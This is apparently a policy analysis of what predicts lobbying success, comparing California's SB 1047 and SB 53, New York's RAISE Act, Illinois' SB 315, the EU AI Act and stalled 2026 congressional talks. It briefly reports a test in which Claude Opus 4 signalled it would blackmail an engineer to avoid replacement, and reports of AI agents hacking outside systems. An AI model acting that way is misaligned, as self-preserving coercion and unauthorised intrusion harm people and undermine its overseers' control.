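For *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, Mahoney (2007) interviewed 149 advocates working on a random sample of 47 issues in Washington and Brussels. The characteristics of the issue mattered much more for lobbying success than the differences between US and EU institutions.

Mahoney's result suggests caution about applying a milestone from one issue to another, even within Washington. But the result is about what makes success more likely, and it doesn't prove that a milestone's predictive value differs between issues. Some issues could be easier to win than others even if having a champion improved the odds equally on all of them.

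The institutional differences that Mahoney did find affect what counts as a win. American outcomes were more often winner-take-all and tended to favour wealthier businesses, which she links to direct elections and private campaign finance. In Brussels, more advocates achieved some of their goals. If most sides get something, a study of EU lobbying needs to measure how much each side got, not just whether it got anything.

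A formal proposal is also far more likely to become law in Brussels than in Washington. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws, and a proposal "almost always becomes law", Mahoney says in the University of Virginia's *Politico quotes Professor Mahoney on EU Lobbying*. About 4% of bills introduced in Congress become law. One exception in Brussels is the AI Liability Directive. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it.

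Later milestones therefore improve an EU forecast less. If 90% of proposals become law, a milestone with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the chance only to 98%. A campaign in Brussels would learn more by following the wording of the proposal, since the law that passes may lack the requirement the campaign wanted.

Lobbyists who mobilised mass public support were more likely to fail in both Brussels and Washington, according to *November Books 6) Brussels versus the Beltway*, a post about Mahoney's later book on the blog From the Heart of Europe. The blogger, who works in the field, suspects that taking an issue outside expert circles is almost an admission of defeat.

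In the 50CAN education campaigns, by contrast, grassroots organising was more common among winners. This may be because some groups mobilise the public as a last resort after private lobbying has failed, while others plan to do so from the start. Counting rallies or letters would treat both groups alike, so a forecaster should also ask what an AI campaign was doing before it went public.

### Measuring success by the text

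*The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver, 2011) studied 2,696 interest groups across 56 EU issues. Lobbying success depended on the relative size of the coalition and how much attention the issue attracted. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect.

*Lobbying in the European Union*, Voltolini's (2013) review of Klüver's book of the same name, explains the method. Klüver used software to estimate each group's position from how often particular words appeared in the comments it submitted to Commission consultations. The software estimated the positions of the Commission's first proposal and the final policy in the same way. Klüver counted a group as successful if the final policy was closer to its position than the first proposal had been.

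Suppose the software places the proposal at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the final law at 6. A group at 8 succeeded, because its gap shrank from 4 points to 2. A group at 3 lost ground, because its gap grew from 1 point to 3. The first group might have had no influence if the Commission was moving that way for other reasons, so the method measures success better than influence.

Klüver's "coalition" means almost the same thing as a "side" in the 98-issue study, which makes the two studies easier to compare. Larger coalitions did better in the EU, while in Washington, sides with more major players had an advantage so small that it could be due to chance. But the studies measured success differently, and Klüver's sample leaves out groups that lobbied only in private, as Voltolini points out.

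The studies agree that an individual group's characteristics are poor predictors. This may be the most transferable finding, although it only helps rule markers out. However, *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* examined six issues and found that groups did better if they had more money or took positions closer to public opinion. Money helped groups make use of public support, but only up to a point. All six issues came from opinion polls, so they were probably better known to the public than a typical EU proposal. The paper warns that its findings may not apply to climate policy in other legislatures.

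### A marker that changes direction

A diverse coalition, which brings together different kinds of interests such as businesses and charities, can be a good sign on one issue and a bad sign on another. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more successful on issues that many advocates were working on, but less successful on issues with little lobbying.

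Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about a political backlash when many groups are watching, so they value broad support more. Competition also gives unlikely allies a reason to overcome their differences. When few groups are watching, a coalition must still work to agree on a position but gains less from doing so.

A study that ignored this difference could conclude that diversity tells us nothing. Here is an example with invented figures:

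| | Winners with a diverse coalition | Losers with a diverse coalition | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy issues | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Quiet issues | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| All issues | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

A state bill to regulate frontier AI usually attracts many lobbyists, so a coalition of unions, parents and technology companies should be a good sign. The same coalition might be a poor sign for a technical amendment that hardly anyone else has noticed. Junk measured attention among advocates rather than the public, so the number of groups lobbying on the bill is a better guide to whether such a coalition is a good sign than the number of news stories about AI.

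The kind of coalition diversity that helps a campaign may also depend on whether legislators or an agency are deciding. In the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), political scientist Maraam Dwidar examined comments that groups submitted jointly on nearly 350 US agency rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisations, but not from bipartisan ones. In Congress and the state legislatures, however, lawmakers with more cosponsors from the other party had somewhat more success with their bills. An AI campaign that recruits both Republicans and Democrats to support a bill might therefore find that bipartisan support helps less once an agency starts writing the detailed rules.

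### Who pays and who benefits

In his theory of why policy areas differ, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread across many people. People with a lot at stake have a strong reason to organise, while people who would each gain or lose a little usually don't.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread widely |
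|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: carmakers oppose safety rules that protect all drivers |
| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics: taxpayers fund a subsidy for one industry | Majoritarian politics: most people pay into and benefit from public pensions |

The 98-issue study provides some support for the theory. Businesses were less likely than citizen groups to get what they wanted when they faced opposition, but much more likely to do so on the rare issues where nobody else took an interest. Client politics would produce this pattern, because the people the policy burdens don't notice it or don't think it's worth a fight. So a lack of opponents could be a very good sign for an industry's own proposal.

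Most frontier AI safety rules look like entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for audits and incident reports that would benefit everyone. Wilson thought such policies needed a skilled advocate who could rouse the public, often using a scandal or crisis. If so, a determined champion and a recent accident would predict success better than the number of groups in a coalition.

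But some of the companies that would bear the costs have asked for rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. A company might want rules because it already follows them, because they would burden its competitors more, or because it fears an accident that would damage the whole industry. Different proposals also belong in different parts of Wilson's table:

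| Proposal | Who mainly pays | Who mainly gains | Marker that should matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | A few developers | The public | A champion or a recent accident |
| Licences that only large firms can easily afford | Smaller developers | The public and large developers | Support from large developers |
| A weak federal rule that overrides state laws | People who lose state protections | Developers | Little organised opposition |
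| A ban on superintelligence | Developers, investors and people who expected to benefit from it | The public | Voters who would change their vote over it |

These are deductions from the theory, and a critic could classify the proposals differently. For example, people who think superintelligence would cure diseases believe a ban would do the public great harm, while those who expect it to kill everyone believe a ban would do almost none. A fair test of the theory would need several people to classify a large set of bills independently, before anyone knew which would pass.

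A company's general support for regulation is also weaker evidence than its support for a particular bill. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, the year after Altman's testimony. When a developer does endorse a bill, campaigners should check whether the bill would require anything the developer doesn't already do.

### What makes AI safety unusual

Political scientists, including Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues, have started to study the politics of AI bills in US states. Research on AI bills alone can identify markers correlated with passage, but only a comparison with other bills can show whether those correlations are different for AI. Until there are more such comparisons, forecasters have to judge how AI's unusual features affect each marker's predictive value.

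Frontier AI is new to most legislators, so many have no settled position on it. A lawmaker who champions it early gives up time for an issue with no established supporters, which should make their commitment more informative. A signature or a favourable rating from advocates should be less informative, since a lawmaker who has just heard of a problem may change their mind after meeting its opponents. Forecasts based on a bill's text should also be less reliable, because a model like Nay's would have hardly any earlier frontier AI bills to learn from.

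The technology also changes much faster than most laws do. A bill that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power may miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less. A finished draft is therefore weaker evidence that a campaign will succeed, as are cosponsors who signed on to a now outdated version two years ago. Recent actions should count for more, particularly a committee's decision to update the text, because members rarely spend time revising a bill they have abandoned.

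Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and which rules would prevent one. An open letter from scientists is therefore a weaker milestone than it would be on a subject where most experts agree, because opponents can publish their own letter. Support from someone who has publicly doubted the danger should be more informative. In the terms of Shiffman and Smith's framework, it suggests that people who disagree about the problem can still agree on a solution.

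Congress could later override a state's AI law, so a governor's signature is a less secure victory than it would normally be. Progress in Congress is also harder to interpret, because the markup of an AI bill might advance national safety rules or a law that mainly stops states from having their own. Campaigners should record whether a federal bill includes preemption before they count its markup as a good sign. State laws may even make federal action more likely, since a company that faces several sets of rules has a reason to want a single one.

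The states offer the best chance to test these predictions. A researcher could train models like FiscalNote's on state bills about every subject except AI, then use them to forecast which AI bills reach the floor in later sessions. If the models did much worse on AI bills than on other bills from the same states and sessions, some markers would not have transferred to AI policy. The researcher could repeat the test with one marker removed at a time to help identify which ones.

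## Which milestones separated the AI safety laws that passed from the bills that failed?

By July 2026, three US states and the European Union had adopted binding safety rules for developers of frontier AI. The closest comparison between a win and a loss is in California, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

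### Two California bills with similar records

SB 1047 had most of the markers that campaigners look for. Wiener was a determined champion with a finished text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means they worked with its author to promote it. The last two also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project.

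The votes were similar too. The dates and counts below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) and *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53).

| Step | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First committee vote | 9–0, 2 April | 13–0, 25 March |
| First Senate vote | 32–1, 21 May | 37–0, 28 May |
| Assembly privacy committee | 8–0, 18 June | 9–0, 16 July |
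| Assembly appropriations committee | 11–3, 15 August | 11–1, 29 August |
| Assembly vote | 48–16, 28 August | 59–7, 12 September |
| Final Senate vote on the amended bill | 30–9, 29 August | 29–8, 13 September |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed, 29 September | Signed, 29 September |

Early reports gave the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 41–9. Members can add their votes after the roll call, which probably explains why later counts differ.

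SB 53 did better than SB 1047 in the Assembly but got one fewer vote in favour in the final Senate vote. Nobody could have predicted from those two Senate results that SB 1047 would be vetoed and SB 53 signed. Opposition to both bills also grew late, and neither had more than one vote against it in any committee or chamber before August.

A unanimous vote is weak evidence of a bill's prospects if it comes before the author adds major provisions. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 when the bill was much smaller, mainly protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster for researchers. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* recorded no timely opposition. Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports in July, and trade groups then opposed the bill.

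Counting supporters would not have helped much to predict which bills passed either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than 50 names in support and nine in opposition. But Encode appears under three different names, and the list still includes the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. SB 1047 also had support from outside the AI safety field, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

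Poll results on SB 1047 varied with who paid for the poll. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in summer 2024 that 59% to 70% of Californians supported the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% support. A forecaster could have cited polling to predict either that the bill would succeed or that it would fail.

### What the governor signalled beforehand

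The clearest difference between the bills was how Newsom behaved before they reached his desk. In August 2024, his spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that he would evaluate SB 1047 "on its merits". On 17 September, Newsom told a technology conference in San Francisco that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect". Traders on Manifold expected a veto, so they evidently took such signals seriously.

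In 2025, Newsom was involved much earlier. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier AI. They published their report in June, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 in response. Wiener later thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Shortly before signing the bill, Newsom promoted California as a leader in AI regulation in a conversation with Bill Clinton (AP News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*, 2025).

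A forecaster could have used the report and the July rewrite, because both were public more than two months before Newsom signed the bill. They showed that Newsom, the one person who could stop the bill, had helped define an acceptable version. Wiener's thanks came after the decision, too late to inform a forecast.

### Why did SB 53 become law?

The most obvious explanation is that SB 53 asked for less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

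| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, with the strictest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, including being able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
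| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing emergency services office receives incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53.

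SB 53 also became weaker in its last two months. In July, the Assembly privacy committee added a requirement for outside audits, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. By 5 September, Wiener had removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A campaign that counted the July committee vote as a win for audits would have had to change its assessment within eight weeks.

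However, SB 53 kept the feature that Newsom had criticised most directly. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and places its heaviest duties on an even smaller group, developers with large revenues. Business groups pointed this out in their letter against the bill, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

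A campaign that took the veto message literally might therefore have extended the next bill to smaller developers, and probably drawn more opposition. Wiener instead reduced the bill's requirements, and Newsom signed it. If an official is also trying to avoid offending a bill's supporters, their stated reasons for refusing it are a poor guide to what would change their mind.

The expert report may also explain why SB 53 passed. Newsom wrote in the veto message that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and the report provided some of that evidence. His office, Wiener and a co-sponsor all connected SB 53 to the report, the co-sponsor in Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025). The report also let Newsom sign a frontier AI law without appearing to reverse his veto a year earlier.

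But the bill did not follow the report closely. The experts emphasised independent evaluation of safety measures, yet Wiener dropped the audits. SB 53 also has a threshold based on a developer's size, which the experts cautioned against. The report seems to have mattered more as political cover than as a source for the bill's provisions. Newsom may also have commissioned it because he was already willing to sign something. Politicians sometimes commission reports to put off a decision, so this marker would need testing on bills where a report was commissioned but no law followed.

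Newsom later signed SB 813, another bill that drew on the report. It sets up a system of outside assessments that is voluntary for developers, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as one of the panel's main recommendations.

A split among AI companies could also explain the result. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. Its support made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier developer could accept the bill. Anthropic also told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, which made the bill easier for the company to endorse but also means the law requires less change.

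The industry had been divided over SB 1047 as well. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024 and told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it publicly. In 2025, Anthropic's support was stronger, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet moved from opposing Wiener's bill to opposing it unless he amended it further.

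Even on the day of the 2024 veto, CalChamber (2024) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and said work on new standards would continue the next year. Opponents who talk about future standards have probably accepted that there will be another bill.

Anthropic's endorsement came three days after the amendments of 5 September, so the narrower text may have caused the split. If so, counting the narrower text and the split as separate reasons for the win would overstate the evidence.

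Events may also have helped. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a warning letter from AI company employees. A year later, the committee could also cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 signalled that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Congress had still not regulated frontier AI, and Newsom gave this as a reason to act. But he had made the same point about Congress when he vetoed SB 1047, so federal inaction alone cannot explain much of the change.

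The text, the report, the companies' positions and the available evidence all changed between the two decisions, so one pair of bills can't show which change was decisive. The narrower text seems the best-supported explanation, because in a second case a governor signed a frontier AI bill only after weakening it.

### New York: a governor rewrites the bill

The second case is New York's RAISE Act. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes championed the bill, which passed both chambers in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of the text in 2026.

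The version that passed in June set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the changes, the maximums were $1 million and $3 million, and the act's structure closely resembled SB 53's. New York kept some stricter rules, such as requiring serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The New York case is a more controlled comparison than the California one, because the text changed while the bill, its champions and the year stayed the same. This suggests that Hochul's agreement depended on the bill's contents, although she might have accepted a stronger version if legislators had refused to compromise.

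The negotiations were hard to interpret at the time, and the act's odds on Manifold fell days before Hochul signed it. A governor who demands a rewrite may be looking for a way to sign the bill, whereas Newsom had little reason to negotiate over a bill he could veto at the end of the session.

### Illinois: 18 days from text to passage

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law covers the same kinds of developers as SB 53 and requires similar safety frameworks and incident reports. It was also the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

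Illinois' audit requirement shows that a later bill need not be weaker than SB 53 to pass. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York already required a single audit. However, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says New York required none. Illinois developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks do not start until 2028.

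Auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework, according to Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill (Capitol News Illinois, republished by WTOP News). A company could pass the audit even if its framework allowed it to release a dangerous model.

The introduction of SB 315 was not a useful milestone because the bill did not yet concern AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, the bill started in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with AI safety rules. The bill passed both chambers by 29 May.

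Cosponsors came late as well. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 31 senators eventually cosponsored the bill with Edly-Allen, but only 8 of them, including just one of the eight Republicans, had joined before the Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May. Every House cosponsor joined on 27 May, the day the bill passed there 110–0. Most of the names on the final list are a result of the bill's success, so the list doesn't show that broad bipartisan support carried it through.

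The best early sign came in April, before Edly-Allen filed the text, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the company saw a role for Illinois, New York and California in developing "aligned frameworks". OpenAI and Anthropic both later supported the bill. TechNet objected unsuccessfully to the audits in May.

OpenAI had reason to welcome a third state law that resembled the first two. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators were copying the other states partly at the urging of industry lobbyists. Once California had acted, a similar law in Illinois added little to a large developer's costs and reduced the risk of a very different law. Industry support is therefore a better sign of success in the second or third state than it would have been in the first, where no template existed.

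### A bill that died without its campaign losing

Edly-Allen had also introduced SB 3312 in the same legislature, under nearly the same title. PRIA's *AI Safety Measures Act* still lists it as in committee. Mark Walker, Meg Loughran Cappel and Rachel Ventura cosponsored SB 3312 and later SB 315.

SB 3312 should not count as a defeat, because its sponsor got a law on the same subject a few months later. The same is true of bills in Congress that leaders absorb into larger ones. Anyone comparing bills by number would count SB 3312 as a failure that had a champion, a draft and cosponsors.

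SB 1047 raises the same problem over a longer period. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. Two of the three sponsors went on to sponsor SB 53. They won one of their two bills, but if both bills count as a single campaign, that campaign succeeded in about 20 months, with a much weaker law than they first wanted.

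### The European Union: opponents who could not block alone

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models were a late addition to a larger law, the AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal included no specific duties for the developers of such models. National governments added some provisions in December 2022. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular, the European Parliament added more extensive rules, with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache leading the work.

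In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed that developers write codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a prominent developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped would compete with American companies.

In the 98-issue study of Washington lobbying, opposition from the administration was a bad sign. But the three governments could not veto a law as a president can. Blocking an EU law takes at least four countries with 35% of the EU's population. The three represented nearly half the population, so they needed one more ally.

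They settled for a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation and a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Only developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. All 27 governments endorsed the deal in February 2024, Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

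The resistance probably weakened the rules but did not stop them. The AI Act as a whole was always likely to pass, because most Commission proposals do. It was uncertain whether the rules for general-purpose models would survive, and a forecaster could judge their chances only from the negotiating texts.

Disputes and delays continued after the Act was adopted. The code of practice that explains how developers can comply was due by May 2025 but came out in July, and Meta refused to sign it. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026 and gives developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, but it left the starting date for general-purpose models unchanged.

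### The cases side by side

The table shows what an observer could have seen before each outcome.

| Case | Champion and draft | Hearings and votes | Coalition | Industry | Executive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Wiener, February 2024 | First committee vote April 2024; passed both chambers August | AI safety and economic justice groups, June 2024 | Trade groups opposed, June 2024; Anthropic mildly positive, August | Newsom uncommitted in August 2024, worried in September | Vetoed September 2024 |
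| SB 53, California | Wiener, January 2025 | First committee vote March 2025; passed both chambers September | Safety groups, unions and child-safety groups, September 2025 | Trade groups opposed or wanted changes; Anthropic in favour, September 2025 | Newsom's experts reported in June 2025 | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Bores and Gounardes, March 2025 | Passed both chambers June 2025 | Encode and other safety groups, 2025 | A super PAC with AI industry backers targeted Bores, November 2025 | Hochul sought a rewrite, December 2025 | Signed December 2025 |
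| SB 315, Illinois | Edly-Allen, May 2026 | First committee vote and passage by both chambers, May 2026 | Secure AI and other advocates, spring 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; TechNet against audits, May 2026 | Pritzker said he would sign | Signed July 2026 |
| SB 3312, Illinois | Edly-Allen, 2026 | Still in committee | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable | Replaced by SB 315 |
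| General-purpose AI rules, EU | Benifei and Tudorache, June 2023 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Researchers and civil society groups, November 2023 | European developers opposed, 2023 | France, Germany and Italy opposed, November 2023 | Adopted May 2024 |

*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* reported Pritzker's promise after the legislature had passed SB 315, so the promise would have been useful as a predictor only in the last few weeks.

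SB 1047 and the four measures that became law all had a champion, a draft, a coalition and winning votes in the legislature, so these milestones don't explain why SB 1047 failed. They may still separate all five from the many AI bills that never got a vote. A new campaign needs to know how to get a bill that far, while a campaign that already has majorities needs to know what could still stop it.

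Industry's position only partly separates the laws that passed from the bills that failed. Endorsements from frontier developers were strongest in Illinois and weakest in the EU, and both adopted rules. Some companies or trade groups objected in all five cases. Knowing only whether industry opposed a bill would therefore not help a forecaster, but the strength and timing of support from the companies it regulates might.

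The executive's position separates the American cases best. Newsom had helped shape SB 53, Hochul had negotiated a version of the RAISE Act she could accept, and Pritzker had promised to sign SB 315. Newsom had done none of this for SB 1047. The European case fits only if the milestone is limited to people who can block a measure alone, which France, Germany and Italy could not do.

This agrees with the 98-issue study, but part of the agreement is true by definition, because a governor decides whether to sign and a promise to sign is very close to the outcome itself. The promise is more useful as a milestone the earlier a campaign learns of it. That was about three months before the signature for SB 53 and days before it for the RAISE Act.

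### How little five cases can prove

This comparison has four wins and only one clear loss, so it is easy to find a marker that separates them by chance. Suppose a researcher checks ten markers unrelated to success, each with an independent 50% chance of being present in each case. Any one marker has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in all four wins and absent from the loss, or the reverse. The chance that at least one of the ten separates the cases this way is about 48%.

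The real cases are weaker evidence than coin tosses because they influenced one another. New York and Illinois took much of their text from California, and companies supported the later laws partly because the first one existed. The three state laws are therefore closer to one success than to three. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, Hochul would have had no signed law to copy, and Illinois might not have acted.

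A better sample would include every state bill that set safety duties for frontier developers, with the text, the governor's statements and the companies' positions recorded on fixed dates before anyone knew the result. It would also need a rule for handling bills like SB 3312. Until such a sample exists, the cases are most useful for showing which milestones are not enough. SB 1047 had a champion, a finished draft and majorities in both chambers, but it still failed.

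### Should campaigns ask for less?

If the narrower text saved SB 53, campaigns might conclude that they should start with a modest bill. The sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is sometimes cited against that conclusion. Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and found that 68% of those with bolder goals won acceptance, compared with 56% of those with modest ones.

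Gamson counted a group as accepted when its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, for example by consulting or negotiating with it. He measured separately whether groups obtained the benefits they wanted. A group can be accepted without winning a law, so the 68% is not a success rate for bold bills. The gap is also small for a study of this size. It would amount to about three groups even if the 53 groups had divided evenly between bold and modest goals.

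The 50CAN education campaigns are more relevant to this question, and they won far more often when their goals were small. Their results are compatible with Gamson's, since large demands could make a group harder to ignore while also being less likely to be granted.

SB 1047 may be an example of both. The bill failed, but Newsom then commissioned the report, and a year later his staff worked with Wiener on a bill he would sign. In Gamson's terms, the campaign gained acceptance before it gained a law. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Without the fight over SB 1047, the report and SB 53 might not exist.

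It is also possible that a bill like SB 53 would have passed in 2024, a year earlier, if Wiener had started with one. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than the governor wanted, and the state ended up with California's template plus a shorter reporting deadline, which suggests that asking for more may gain a little. Illinois adopted requirements that went beyond California's, but only after two other states had made the rest of the bill familiar.

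Gamson also found that groups rarely succeeded when they wanted to remove or replace their opponents rather than change what those opponents did. Audits and incident reports leave AI companies in business, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would stop several of them from building what they say they exist to build. A campaign for such a ban can therefore take little encouragement from Gamson's figures for bold goals in general.

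## Why has Congress passed no frontier AI safety law despite champions, drafts and public concern?

Three states and the European Union had adopted rules for frontier developers by 4 December 2026, but Congress had passed none. Negotiators were about to add AI measures to the annual defence bill, but these restrict chip sales to China and place no safety duties on the companies that build AI models. Congress had passed no such rules even though the year had produced senior champions in both parties, several drafts, committee votes and a wave of public alarm.

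### The House package

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and two more members from each party released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for handling "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies that broke the rules could have owed up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

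Safety groups objected to that exchange immediately. ARI was already running ads in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption. Some of the groups that had asked for federal rules therefore opposed the summer's first bipartisan draft.

The draft was 269 pages and covered subjects from research funding to teacher training. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. Saxena also describes the eleven as spread across several committees, so the Science Committee may have approved fewer.

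The safety rules went into a separate bill, the Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to reviews by independent organisations. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had not held a hearing on it by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December.

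Eleven committee approvals were weak evidence that safety rules would pass, because dividing the draft let its easier parts advance while the disputed part was still pending. On a bill tracker, the approvals would look like a breakthrough, since about 30% of bills that get that far in Congress become law.

### The Senate talks

The most powerful champions were in the Senate. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, largely controls which bills reach the floor, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, decides which bills it marks up. Both were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, who said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

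Thune and Klobuchar had already introduced an AI accountability bill in 2023 (GZERO Media, *Senators push bipartisan AI bill for increased transparency, accountability*, 2023). It got through committee but did not become law. By the summer of 2026, their partnership was good evidence that they cared about the subject but weaker evidence that they could pass a bill, although Thune had gained a much stronger position since 2023.

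In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning followed reports that AI agents had hacked outside systems. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world on 14 September.

For a few days, this seemed to help the bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that insiders considered the bill the only proposal with a chance before 2027 and that senators might introduce it the following week. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had just written that the "AI policy window is open, for now".

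The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. The bill would have required companies to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. Kennedy thought a broader bill would be impossible before the election and unlikely afterwards.

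*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Descriptions of the prospects for legislation went from an open window to a shut one in one week, and from momentum to a standstill in less than three. These descriptions reasonably summarized what insiders were saying. But a forecaster who raised the bill's chances on 10 September because of the word "momentum" would have been relying on a draft that the senators had neither published nor introduced.

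### What blocked the Senate bill

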